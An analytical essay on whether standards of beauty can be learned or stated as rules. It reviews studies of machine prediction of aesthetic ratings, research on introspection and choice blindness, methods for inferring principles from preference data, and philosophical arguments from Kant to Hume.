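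Carbon and Hesslinger's experiment is too small and brief to support their conclusion that stable standards of artistic quality are a delusion. Every participant studied one version of the portrait before rating the blends, so there is no baseline, and the session lasted only half an hour. The two versions are also very similar in composition, and people may adjust their standards between them while still agreeing that both are better than a beginner's sketch.

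Fashions can reverse over decades. Carbon and Hesslinger cite earlier work by Carbon on a cycle of preference between curved and straight car designs. Cars were rounded in the 1950s, boxy in the 1970s and 1980s, and rounded again in the 1990s. The cars manufacturers built are only indirect evidence of what people liked, but a general preference for curves evidently didn't prevent several years of enthusiasm for straight edges.

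### When a good rule moves

The guarantees from learning theory assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a learner in Boston arrives at the rule "consonant pairs are more pleasant". The effect there is 1.21 standard deviations, so under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, one Boston listener's average rating of consonant pairs would be higher than another's average rating of dissonant pairs about 80% of the time. Among the Tsimane' in the Amazon, the effect is 0.10, and the same short rule would hold about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

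More data from Boston would not reveal the problem, because a test on new Boston listeners would confirm the 80% figure. The same applies to a program that learns to score car designs from ratings from a single decade.

One remedy is to keep the features and relearn their weights. A program that measures roughness and harmonicity could learn from some of a new group's judgments that roughness still lowers a chord's rating while harmonicity has no effect. That should take far fewer examples than starting from scratch, but it works only if the program already measures what the new group cares about. The Tsimane' preferred wide intervals. Americans' ratings were almost unrelated to width, so a program trained on them could easily have discarded that feature.

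## How well can machines predict beauty ratings?

A program can predict a beauty rating by measuring features of an image, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers can name features such as contrast or symmetry in advance, or take them from a neural network trained for another task, such as recognising objects. In both cases, the program needs people's ratings only to set the weights.

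### Thirteen named features

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, used named features to predict how much people like paintings. They chose 1,001 paintings from genres including impressionism, cubism and abstract art. Seven people rated all of them in a laboratory on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each.

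A computer calculated low-level features from the pixels, such as contrast in hue and brightness, the amount of blur and the size of the largest region in the picture. For the high-level features, 13 people with experience of art judged whether each painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, cold or hot, and negative or positive in mood. A statistical procedure then dropped the features that added little, leaving nine low-level and four high-level ones.

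Suppose a person's baseline rating is 1.5, and their weights are 0.8 for concreteness and −0.3 for brightness contrast. A painting that scores 1 on both features gets a predicted rating of 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 2.0. An abstract painting with the same contrast but a concreteness score of −1 gets 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.4. The full model has 13 weights and a baseline, so it describes each person's taste with 14 numbers.

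The model predicted the ratings of all seven laboratory participants better than chance, whether it learned the weights from the person's own ratings of other paintings, from the other six people or from the online group. Iigaya and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of the variance in taste is universal. But with 1,001 ratings, a correlation of about 0.1 would be enough to pass their test, and that accounts for only 1% of the variance. The model's success with weights learned from other people shows that people share some taste in paintings, but Leder's split into shared and private taste is a better guide to how much they share.

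The weights also predicted ratings of a different kind of image. Another 382 people rated 716 photographs of subjects such as landscapes, animals and food. Using only low-level features, a model trained on the photographs predicted ratings of paintings better than chance, and a model trained on paintings did the same for photographs.

When the researchers fitted separate weights to each online participant, they found three groups. About 78% of people preferred concrete images such as scenery, 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% preferred dynamic images such as cubist paintings. These groups are uncertain because the researchers estimated 14 numbers from only 60 ratings per person. In ordinary regression, estimating k numbers from n ratings increases the unpredictable part of the error by roughly k/n, which is 23% for 60 ratings and 1.4% for 1,001.

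John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, says in Caltech's *Computers predict people's tastes in art* that the model did not explain the parts of taste unique to an individual. He suggests these may depend on a painting's meaning or on the person's past experiences. Learning them would require studying each person more closely, and the results might not apply to anyone else.

That gap matters for proposed uses. In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the study, Zhang and Kreiman imagine an AI guide leading visitors through the Louvre on tours matched to their own taste. A guide that relied on the shared weights would send nearly everyone to the same pictures.

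Zhang and Kreiman also point out that the model had to learn from examples that people had rated. They hope that a future model might develop preferences just from the kinds of visual experience people have. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, describes progress toward this. Even so, researchers still need people's ratings to find out whether a network's activity tracks beauty.

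### Features from a network

Iigaya's team also tried a network called VGG-16, which other researchers had trained to recognise objects. They trained only the last three of its 16 layers on people's average ratings. In a follow-up study, six people each rated 1,000 paintings. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) found that the network was about as accurate as the named features.

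The researchers could also recover the named features from the network's activity. Average hue and saturation were easiest to recover from the early layers, and concreteness and dynamism from the later ones. But a network can contain information about a feature without using it to predict liking, and a brain may work differently from the network, so Zhang and Kreiman are generous in calling the model a breakthrough in understanding how people might judge beauty.

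Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, left the networks unchanged. They showed each image to a network and recorded the activity in one layer as a list of numbers. If the list was very long, they reduced it to 5,830 numbers, each a random mixture of the originals, which nearly preserves how similar the images are to each other. They then fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict people's average ratings, with a penalty on large weights. To test it, they predicted each image's rating using weights fitted to all the other images.

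They repeated this for every layer of 180 networks. One set of 900 varied images had ratings for beauty, pleasantness and emotional intensity. The other set, from Vessel's study of faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks, had ratings for beauty only. The 72 networks trained on a standard collection of object photographs explained an average of 53.5% of the explainable variance, meaning the variance that remains after allowing for the noise ceiling. The best purely visual network explained 72.9%. (A conference version, Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect*, gives these figures as 53% and 72%.)

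Those headline figures combine all three kinds of rating. For beauty alone, the average network explained 57% of the explainable variance in the varied images and 61% in Vessel's. The 61% is probably too high, because Conwell and colleagues divide the squared correlation by the square of the ratings' reliability, whereas the usual correction divides by the reliability. The difference hardly matters for the varied images, where the reliability is 0.989. For Vessel's images, the reliability is 0.862, and the usual correction lowers 61% to about 52%.

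Training greatly improved the networks' predictions. Every trained network beat an untrained copy of itself, and the deepest layers usually predicted best. But networks trained on the photographs without labels did as well as those trained to name the objects.

The most accurate network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, explained 87%. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, some of which probably called the picture beautiful, so it may have learned about beauty from them. It also saw far more images than most of the other networks. Among networks trained on the same images, learning from captions instead of images alone added 4 or 5 percentage points for two network sizes and nothing for a third. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) examines the role of language with the same kind of readout.

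A readout learned on one kind of image may be useless on another. Weights fitted to landscapes from one set predicted ratings of landscapes from the other with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.47, but weights fitted to faces predicted ratings of the varied images with a correlation of only 0.055. So the networks don't seem to contain a single quantity that corresponds to beauty in every kind of image.

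### An average is easier to predict than a person

Conwell's readouts predicted the average rating of each image, which is a much easier target than one person's rating. Averaging over many people cancels out most of their noise and private taste.

In Leder's figures for abstract art, shared taste accounts for about 19% of the variance in one woman's ratings, leaving aside how generously she rates overall and how her ratings change between sessions. If 100 such women rate the same artworks, shared taste accounts for about 96% of the variance in their average ratings. A program that captured 70% of the shared taste would therefore explain 67% of the variance in the averages, but only 13% of the variance in one woman's ratings.

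The same effect makes the networks look better than people. The researchers had fitted the readouts to the group's average ratings, while each person was reporting only their own taste. In the set of 900 images, the average network's predictions of beauty were closer to the group's average than 74% of individual people's ratings were. In Vessel's set, they were closer than every person's.

Conwell and colleagues also fitted readouts to individuals, each of whom had rated about 224 of the 900 images. The average correlation for beauty fell from 0.75 to 0.43. Individual correlations ranged from −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.67.

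Ignoring a person's own ratings would have given better predictions. The average of everyone else's ratings correlated with a person's ratings at 0.75, but using it requires other people to have rated the same image. A readout fitted to the group's average doesn't require that, and its predictions should correlate with a typical person's ratings at about 0.56 (0.746 × 0.752), provided its errors are unrelated to that person's private taste. So 224 ratings are too few to learn someone's taste from scratch in this way. It makes more sense to start with the group's taste and learn how the person departs from it, as Higashi's model does.

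People with typical taste were easier to predict (a correlation of 0.68 between typicality and accuracy), even though each person had a separate readout and had rated about the same number of images. Conwell and colleagues take this to mean that unusual tastes are harder to learn from the networks' features. Careless rating might also contribute, because noisy ratings would match neither other people's ratings nor a network's predictions.

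### Films and faces

Most of these studies collect one rating per image, but people's enjoyment of a film changes from moment to moment. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026) had people use a slider to rate a film as they watched it without sound. Thirty-seven people watched *Home*, a nature documentary, and 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, an animation in the style of van Gogh's paintings. The researchers predicted the ratings from 12 features of the frames, covering colour, symmetry, motion and ease of processing.

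They measured success by dividing the average correlation by its standard deviation across viewers, which shows how consistently the model beat chance, not how accurate it was. With weights learned from a viewer's own ratings of other parts of the film, this ratio was 2.03 for the documentary *Home* and 1.58 for the animated film *Loving Vincent*. With weights learned from the other viewers, it was 2.06 for *Home* but only 0.66 for *Loving Vincent*. If the correlations follow a bell curve, the shared weights beat chance for about 98% of *Home* viewers and 75% of *Loving Vincent* viewers. The features could apparently capture the tastes of *Loving Vincent* viewers, but those tastes had less in common.

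Weights learned on one film also predicted ratings of the other, more consistently for *Home* (2.46) than for *Loving Vincent* (0.54). Colour accounted for most of this success, perhaps partly because about 41% of *Loving Vincent* is almost monochrome and viewers rated those scenes lower. Ease of processing did not carry over, because viewers rated frames that were easier to process, by the study's measures, higher in *Home* but lower in *Loving Vincent*.

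Chatbots can rate faces without being fitted to ratings from the people they are compared with. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* that, in experiments by Robin Kramer of the University of Lincoln, ChatGPT's judgments of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness tended to agree with people's. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* that, in a newer study, the chatbots ranked faces well but scored them higher than human judges did.

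A correlation can be perfect even when every predicted rating is too high. Suppose people give four faces average ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a chatbot gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, but the variance explained is −2.2, which means the chatbot's ratings are less accurate than predicting the overall average of 4.5 for every face. The chatbot still ranks each pair of faces correctly, and if it is always two points too high, subtracting two corrects its ratings.

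Dolan suggests the chatbots may be too polite. There could be another reason, since the women in Leder's study also overestimated other people's ratings of faces, by about 0.8 points.

### How many ratings does a program need?

*Aesthetics are Semantically Linear* (Gilley, 2025), a blog post, describes a way to learn one person's taste using verbal features. A language model that can process images looks at up to four photographs the person liked and up to four they disliked, and proposes a phrase that might separate them, such as "unconventional or dramatic perspective". A cheaper model scores every photograph on that phrase from 0 to 1. The program adds the scores to a weighted sum and keeps the phrase only if it improves predictions for photographs held back from the fitting. It ends with five to ten phrases per person.

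The table compares this method with others that learned from known numbers of ratings:

| Method | What it predicts | Ratings it learned from | Correlation with actual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network readout (Conwell and colleagues) | Average beauty rating | 900 averages, each from at least 100 people | 0.75 |
| Network readout (Conwell and colleagues) | One person's beauty ratings | About 224 | 0.43 |
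| Phrases (Gilley) | One person's ratings of photographs | A few hundred | 0.75 (by rank) |
| Higashi's model | One person's ratings of faces | 20, plus other people's ratings | 0.62 |

The studies used different images, so the table can't show which method is best. The numbers of ratings are what the researchers had available, and fewer might have been enough. The film study had more than 4,500 seconds of ratings from each viewer of *Home*, but the slider often stayed still, so successive ratings were far from independent.

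Gilley's result was 0.75, up from 0.668 for the best earlier method on the same collection of photographs. A few hundred ratings may therefore be enough to predict one person's ratings of other photographs if the program starts with the right features.

### How short is a readout?

Conwell's linear readouts were not an especially compact account of taste, even though each was only a list of weights. A readout could contain 5,830 weights for the average ratings of only 900 images. The penalty on large weights reduces this to the equivalent of at most about 330 freely chosen weights, which is still more than one for every three average ratings.

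The list must also take fewer bits to write than it saves. If ratings follow a bell curve, a prediction that correlates with them at r shortens the record of each rating by −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. For a correlation of 0.43, that is about 0.15 bits per rating, or 33 bits over 224 ratings. Even five weights at eight bits each would take 40 bits, so a personal readout of this accuracy would shorten the record only if it predicted many more ratings.

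The network that supplies the features contains much more information. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, or about 4.4 billion bits at 32 bits each. Whether to count them depends on who will use the rule.

If a learner already has the network, it is fair to leave the network's weights out of the rule's length. VGG-16 learned to recognise objects without any beauty ratings, so its features were fixed before the learner saw the rated examples, as the guarantees for short rules require. Choosing the best layer afterwards adds very little to the rule's length. If the 180 networks had 100 layers each, naming one layer would take about 14 bits. People also start with a trained visual system, which is part of the reason a friend can learn someone's taste from a few pictures.

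But the weights can't be used without the network. A readout might give a weight of 0.02 to the 2,417th random mixture of a layer's activity, and no one could apply that weight just by looking at a photograph. The readout is therefore a compact function of learned features, but not a rule anyone could put into words.

Anyone can read Gilley's phrases, but they seem to solve this problem only in part. For one person in the collection, the program found ten phrases, including "primarily landscape or nature scenes" and "absence of prominent people". The phrase with the largest weight, 1.67 points on a five-point scale, was "scenic or aesthetically pleasing subjects". The language model must already know what people find pleasing to apply that phrase, so much of the taste that the short formula seems to explain is already in the scores it takes as input.

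## Can the rules be put into words?

Gilley's program has to guess phrases such as "absence of prominent people" and check each one against a person's ratings. Asking the person would be simpler. If people could state the rules behind their own taste, a learner would need few rated examples, or none. Psychologists have tested people's explanations since the 1970s, usually by changing something that influences a choice and then asking people why they made it.

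### Reasons that miss the cause

In *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a test they ran in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone said no when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who judged four nightgowns that were not identical. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with scent.

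In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Some of these reasons may have been correct, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway.

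An experiment by W. R. Wilson, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, comes closer to aesthetic judgment. People followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. Afterwards they couldn't tell the tones they had heard from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. They couldn't have cited familiarity as a reason, because they didn't know the tones were familiar.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who explain a choice often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. The researchers can't tell from their studies how often this happens, because they deliberately picked situations where they expected people to be wrong about the cause. They admit they were bad at picking, since their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

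Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position itself caused the choice of stockings. People may have examined the pairs from left to right and moved on to the next whenever it was as good as the last. In that case the cause was how they compared the pairs, and asking about position would not reveal it. A commentary published with their review points out that nobody reported this procedure either. It suggests that people had no reason to report, because the stockings were identical, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. That would make the case a poor test of introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process.

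These objections weaken the claim that introspection fails in general, but they help a learner less, because a learner needs to know what caused the judgments. The nightgowns in the study did differ, and some people may have reported the differences correctly. But a learner who copied down their reasons would still have missed the effect of position.

### Giving reasons can change the judgment

Stated reasons may be incomplete, and collecting them can also do harm, because explaining a judgment can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991) found this in *Thinking too much*, when they had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained their choice of university subject.

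The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which comes from a later book by Newell and Shanks, reports the results of Wilson and Schooler's first study, in which students rated five jams. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated at 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose university courses, and analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion.

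The same article raises two doubts about the jam result. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been working from confused memories. Five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too small a group to prove much. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written, in case someone checked.

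Using experts as the standard also has a problem, because a student who disagrees with them may still be happy with the jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and instead measured whether people stayed happy with their choices. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. They all rated the posters and then, alone in the room, picked one to take home.

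Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter phoned about 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.02). Pressure to be consistent is a less likely explanation here than in the jam study, because the women expected to keep their reasons private and watched the experimenter throw the sheets away before they rated the posters.

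Wilson and colleagues later analysed the sheets and found that the women gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (averages of 1.95 and 0.92). For the art posters, the averages were closer (1.59 and 1.20). They infer that some of the women talked themselves into liking the cat because a funny cat is easy to praise and the appeal of a Monet is hard to put into words. They suggest that once the poster was on the wall, the reasons faded and the original taste returned.

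This last step is the least certain. If it is right, regret should appear mainly among women who gave reasons and then took a humorous poster, but the experimenter reached only six of them. Among women who took an art poster, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied than those who didn't.

Giving reasons had the largest effect on women with little education in art. It lowered their average rating of the art posters from 7.4 to 5.6 out of 9 and raised their rating of the humorous ones from 3.6 to 6.1. The ratings of women who had taken more art courses changed much less, although this comparison included only 35 people. A developer who asks annotators to justify each choice may therefore get different choices, particularly from annotators without expertise.

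### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, collected people's explanations for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

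People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every later sign that they had noticed raises the figure to no more than 26%. In most of the other trials, people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Sauerland (2014) adds in *This is the person you selected* that when the trick was described to participants, most were confident they would have noticed it.

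Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the others in emotion, detail or certainty. Some explanations given after a swap mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so they couldn't have been about the original choice. But others mentioned something that only the original face had, such as a smile, so people sometimes still gave their real reason after a swap.

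*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) lists later experiments that reported the effect with sounds, touch, tastes and smells, but it disputes that people are blind to the swaps. The researchers tested 64 people on a computer, swapping the picture in eight of 30 trials. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected. Participants then said they had noticed swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened more in swapped trials, whether or not they reported the swap.

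This is good evidence that people register more than they report, but weaker evidence that they were fully aware of the swaps. Pupils may widen at something a person hasn't consciously noticed, and people who have just learned of a trick may overstate what they saw. In the first of the two experiments, participants also had to guess which photograph had scored higher in a competition, so they weren't necessarily choosing the one they liked.

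Social pressure seems to contribute to choice blindness. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems less reliable. According to *The Psychologist*, Johansson said that interviews after the original study had ruled out fear of speaking up. But someone too polite to challenge the experimenter during the task might also be too polite in the interview.

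It makes little difference to a learner which side is right. Whether people missed the swap or noticed it and made up a reason, they fluently explained a preference they didn't have, and raters couldn't tell these explanations from ordinary ones by tone or detail.

### Why do you like that spiral?

Stated reasons are sometimes close to something measurable. Hübner and Goodarzi (2025), in *Individual preferences for certain types of spirals*, first had 118 people rate 15 spirals. The gap between turns stays the same in an Archimedean spiral, as in a coil of rope, and grows in a logarithmic spiral. A golden spiral is a logarithmic spiral that widens by the golden ratio with every quarter turn.

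The average ratings of the 15 spirals ranged only from 46 to 57 out of 100, but people disagreed strongly. When a program grouped people with similar ratings, 28% fell into a group that preferred Archimedean spirals and 38% into one that preferred golden spirals and others that widen quickly. The two groups' average ratings were almost opposite (a correlation of −0.96). The remaining third liked most of the spirals, with a slight preference for those that widen moderately.

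Three measurements of a spiral (its width, the length of its line and its balance) explained about 90% to 96% of the variance in each group's average ratings. These percentages are high partly because the researchers fitted three weights to only 15 averages, in groups they had formed from the same ratings. The measurements and group membership together explained 32% of the variance in individual ratings.

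In a second experiment, 79 people compared an Archimedean, a logarithmic and a golden spiral, two at a time, and gave 335 written reasons for their choices. People who chose the Archimedean spiral mostly said it was more uniform or more symmetrical, which fits the measurements well. People who chose the golden spiral over the Archimedean one called it minimalist or interesting, or said it reminded them of something, often a wave. People who chose it over the logarithmic spiral most often called it elegant.

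People who preferred the Archimedean spiral could state something close to a rule, "choose the more uniform spiral," which a stranger could apply with a ruler. Those who preferred the golden spiral mostly named impressions such as elegance, and a stranger couldn't apply "choose the more elegant one" without knowing what that person finds elegant. But uniformity may not be why people chose the Archimedean spiral. Anyone who compares the spirals can see that it is more uniform, and would probably say so whatever the real reason for their choice.

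### How much of a picture's beauty survives a caption?

People may struggle to explain their taste because words can't express what they see. Conwell's group tested this in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, using the same 900 varied images as in their work on predicting average beauty ratings. A readout from a CLIP network that processed the images explained 83% of the explainable variance in those ratings.

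The researchers then had a program called CLIPCap write a caption for each image. They gave only the captions to GPT-2, an early language model, and fitted a readout to its activity. This readout explained 39%, compared with 19% for one based on how often each word appeared in the same captions.

Most of the loss occurred when the program turned the image into a caption. When GPT-2 received CLIP's information about the image directly, its activity predicted the ratings as well as CLIP's own did, so GPT-2 could represent the relevant information that the caption left out.

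The researchers also tried two other captioning programs and two other language models. The table shows the share of explainable variance that each combination explained from the caption alone:

| Program that wrote the captions | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL (larger) | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 39% | 39% | 52% |
| CLIP-Caption-Reward | 46% | 45% | 55% |
| GIT | 42% | 48% | 60% |

The original 39% understated what the captions contained, since SBERT, a model designed to represent whole sentences, got 52% from the same captions. Better captions then raised the figure to 60%. The captioning programs all date from 2022 or earlier and typically wrote one plain sentence per image. Current models can describe the light, layout and mood at length, so verbal descriptions can probably yield well over 60%. A new test would have to exclude words such as "stunning" from the descriptions, because they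 give away the judgment being predicted.

The 19% for word counts is probably too low as well. With only 900 images, a word that appears in a single caption can't help predict the rating of any other image. A language model represents "shore" and "beach" as similar, but a word count treats them as unrelated.

The experiment shows how well words can describe a picture, not how well they can state a taste. The caption "a beach at sunset" predicts a high rating only if the learner already knows that people like beaches and sunsets. That knowledge was in the readout's weights, which nobody could read as a rule. Gilley's more recent method instead puts the taste into words and scores the photographs themselves.

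### Named concepts and a remainder

Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, built an image scorer that measures how much named concepts leave out. For each concept, such as "vivid colour", they took the 100 photographs people had rated highest for it and the 100 rated lowest. A CLIP network converted each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and the program found the direction in those numbers that best separated the two sets. A new photograph's score for the concept is how far it lies in that direction. The predicted beauty rating is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

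They then added a residual term, a second weighted sum that uses all 1,024 numbers to predict whatever the concepts missed. They tested the scorer on two collections of photographs (AADB and PARA) and two of artworks (LAPIS and BAID). Squaring the paper's correlations gives the variance explained:

| Collection | Number of named concepts | Concepts alone | With residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADB | 11 | 49% | 56% |
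| PARA | 9 | 69% | 81% |
| LAPIS | 33 | 64% | 66% |
| BAID | 33 | 12% | 23% |

In the first three collections, the named concepts alone achieved at least 84% of the full scorer's performance, a strong result for nine to 33 weights. The paper's example from AADB is a photograph with an actual rating of 0.80 out of 1. The concepts alone predicted 0.67, and adding the residual raised the prediction to 0.79.

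However, the residual term removes much of the clarity. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers, so adding the residual produces another weighted sum of those numbers. The full scorer is therefore an ordinary readout with the contribution of the named concepts listed separately. On both photograph collections, it was about as accurate as an ordinary readout from the same network.

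Some of the concept names are also less informative than they seem. The concept with the largest weight in AADB was "interesting content", but to use it, someone else would need to know what these raters found interesting. In PARA it was "composition", but people may have praised a photograph's composition because they already liked the photograph, which would make the concept partly a second measure of beauty.

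The concepts for artworks, 26 styles and seven genres, are easier to check. In LAPIS, flower paintings had the largest positive weight, and Minimalism and abstract art were near the bottom. In BAID, Abstract Expressionism had the largest positive weight. BAID's scores come from votes in online contests, often with a set theme, so they partly reflect popularity and how well a work fitted the theme. The same concepts could describe both collections, but they needed different weights for each.

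### From choices to principles

Preference data for language models contain choices without explanations, so a developer who wants a written rule has to infer one. Findeis and colleagues call their method Inverse Constitutional AI because it reverses a training method that starts from a "constitution", or list of written principles. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads pairs of responses, sees which one the annotator chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "prefer the response with a concrete example".
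2. The program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs. It decides which response the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
4. The program counts how often each principle agreed with the annotator and how often it disagreed, and keeps those with the best balance.
5. A language model receives the final list and tries to reproduce the annotator's choices.

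Suppose there are 100 choices. The principle about concrete examples applies to 40 of them and matches the annotator's choice in 28, so the program keeps it. "Prefer the more polite response" applies to 50 and matches the annotator's choice in 25, which is no better than chance, so the program drops it.

In the first step, the language model guesses at plausible reasons for a choice, much as Nisbett and Wilson think people do when they explain themselves. Unlike the shoppers' explanations, these guesses are then tested, in the third and fourth steps. On the stocking data, a principle such as "prefer the softer pair" would have failed the test because the pairs were identical. But the program could have found the true pattern only if someone had recorded the position of each pair and the model had proposed position as a reason. A principle can also pass the test because it correlates with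 the real cause, so a list of principles that predicts an annotator's choices well may not give the annotator's reasons for making them.

In a test by Clifford and colleagues, a language model with a short list of 30 principles recovered 64.5% of held-back choices. How good that is depends on the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given annotators' inconsistency. Suppose annotators would repeat 80% of their choices if asked again, and every choice is equally likely to change. Even a perfect predictor would then match only about 89% of their choices. The list would achieve 14.5 of the 39 percentage points available above chance (50%), or a little over a third.

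Movva and colleagues' method, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, finds features before naming them. It converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network learns to rebuild these differences from a limited set of features, using only a few for each pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and labels it, for example as "uses headings and lists". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred.

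Because the features come from the text, this method can find patterns that nobody would think to propose as a reason. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. If the reward model predicted the preferred response 70% of the time, for example, the features would predict it about 63% of the time. Both methods therefore recover a substantial part of the pattern in the choices, though they were tested on different data and the 63% is only an illustration.

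A written list compresses the choices in the strict sense only if it saves more bits than it takes to store. Recording which of two responses won takes one bit. A predictor that is right 64.5% of the time reduces that to about 0.94 bits on average, a saving of 6%. If each of the 30 principles has 60 characters, the list takes 14,400 bits at eight bits per character, and it would have to predict about 234,000 choices to save that many. Even if file compression shrank the list to a tenth of that size, it would have to predict about 23,000 choices. Anyone who doesn't already have the language model that applies the list would need far more, because the model's size would count too.

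## Must there be a pattern if taste can be learned?

The principles that programs infer from people's choices predict only some of those choices. Better principles might predict the rest, but many philosophers have long held that none could, because no description of an object settles whether it is beautiful. Their opponents reply that anything people can learn from examples must contain a pattern.

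### Reasons that prove nothing

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that no rule can compel a person to find something beautiful. If a listener does not enjoy a poem, the poet may cite famous critics and their rules, but the listener will refuse to let a proof decide. Yet Kant also thought that people who call a thing beautiful are both reporting that they like it and demanding that everyone else agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* calls these two conditions subjectivity and universality.

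If critics can't prove their verdicts, it is unclear why they give reasons. The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg addressed this puzzle in *Critical Communication* (1949). In one of his examples, a critic praises El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* by pointing out that the outline of the figures in front rises and falls like a wave. This would prove the painting good only if wavy outlines made paintings better in general, which nobody believes. Isenberg argued that the critic is telling viewers where to look, so that they follow the outline and see for themselves a quality that the words didn't convey.

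*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) gave the most detailed argument against rules. It concerns words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", which people need taste to apply. Sibley agreed that the qualities these words describe depend on features anyone can see, so a vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and curving lines. But he denied that any set of such features is enough to establish that a vase is delicate.

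He compared "delicate" with "intelligent". Nobody can define "intelligent" exactly, but suppose a woman masters facts quickly, plays good chess and solves hard mathematical problems. Each of these can only count towards her being intelligent, and with enough of them, nobody can reasonably deny that she is. But however complete a description of a vase's colour and shape is, someone can accept all of it and still wonder whether the vase is delicate.

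One reason is that pale colour, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are typical of both delicate and insipid things. Another is that the same feature can help or harm, as when regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous.

Sibley did allow some rules. A painting of only pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background can't be garish, so a description can rule out an aesthetic word. He also accepted that thinner glass is often more delicate, and that a gruesome enough description of a face might guarantee that it is ugly, but he considered such cases marginal. He insisted that the general difficulty was not a lack of words or "extreme complexity", and that naming every shade and curve would not remove it.

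Mary Mothersill extended the denial to beauty in *Beauty Restored* (1984). She held that there are no laws of taste, but that some judgments of beauty are still true. In her account, a beautiful thing pleases because of properties so specific that only something indistinguishable from it would share them. If nothing more general could be said about what pleases people, taste would be a list with a separate entry for every distinguishable object, and the woman who sorted 1,000 photographs could teach a learner nothing about the next one.

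### Good judges and general criteria

David Hume thought that some verdicts on art are plainly absurd. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he wrote that calling John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, Milton's equal is like thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of judges with good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of other works and no prejudice.

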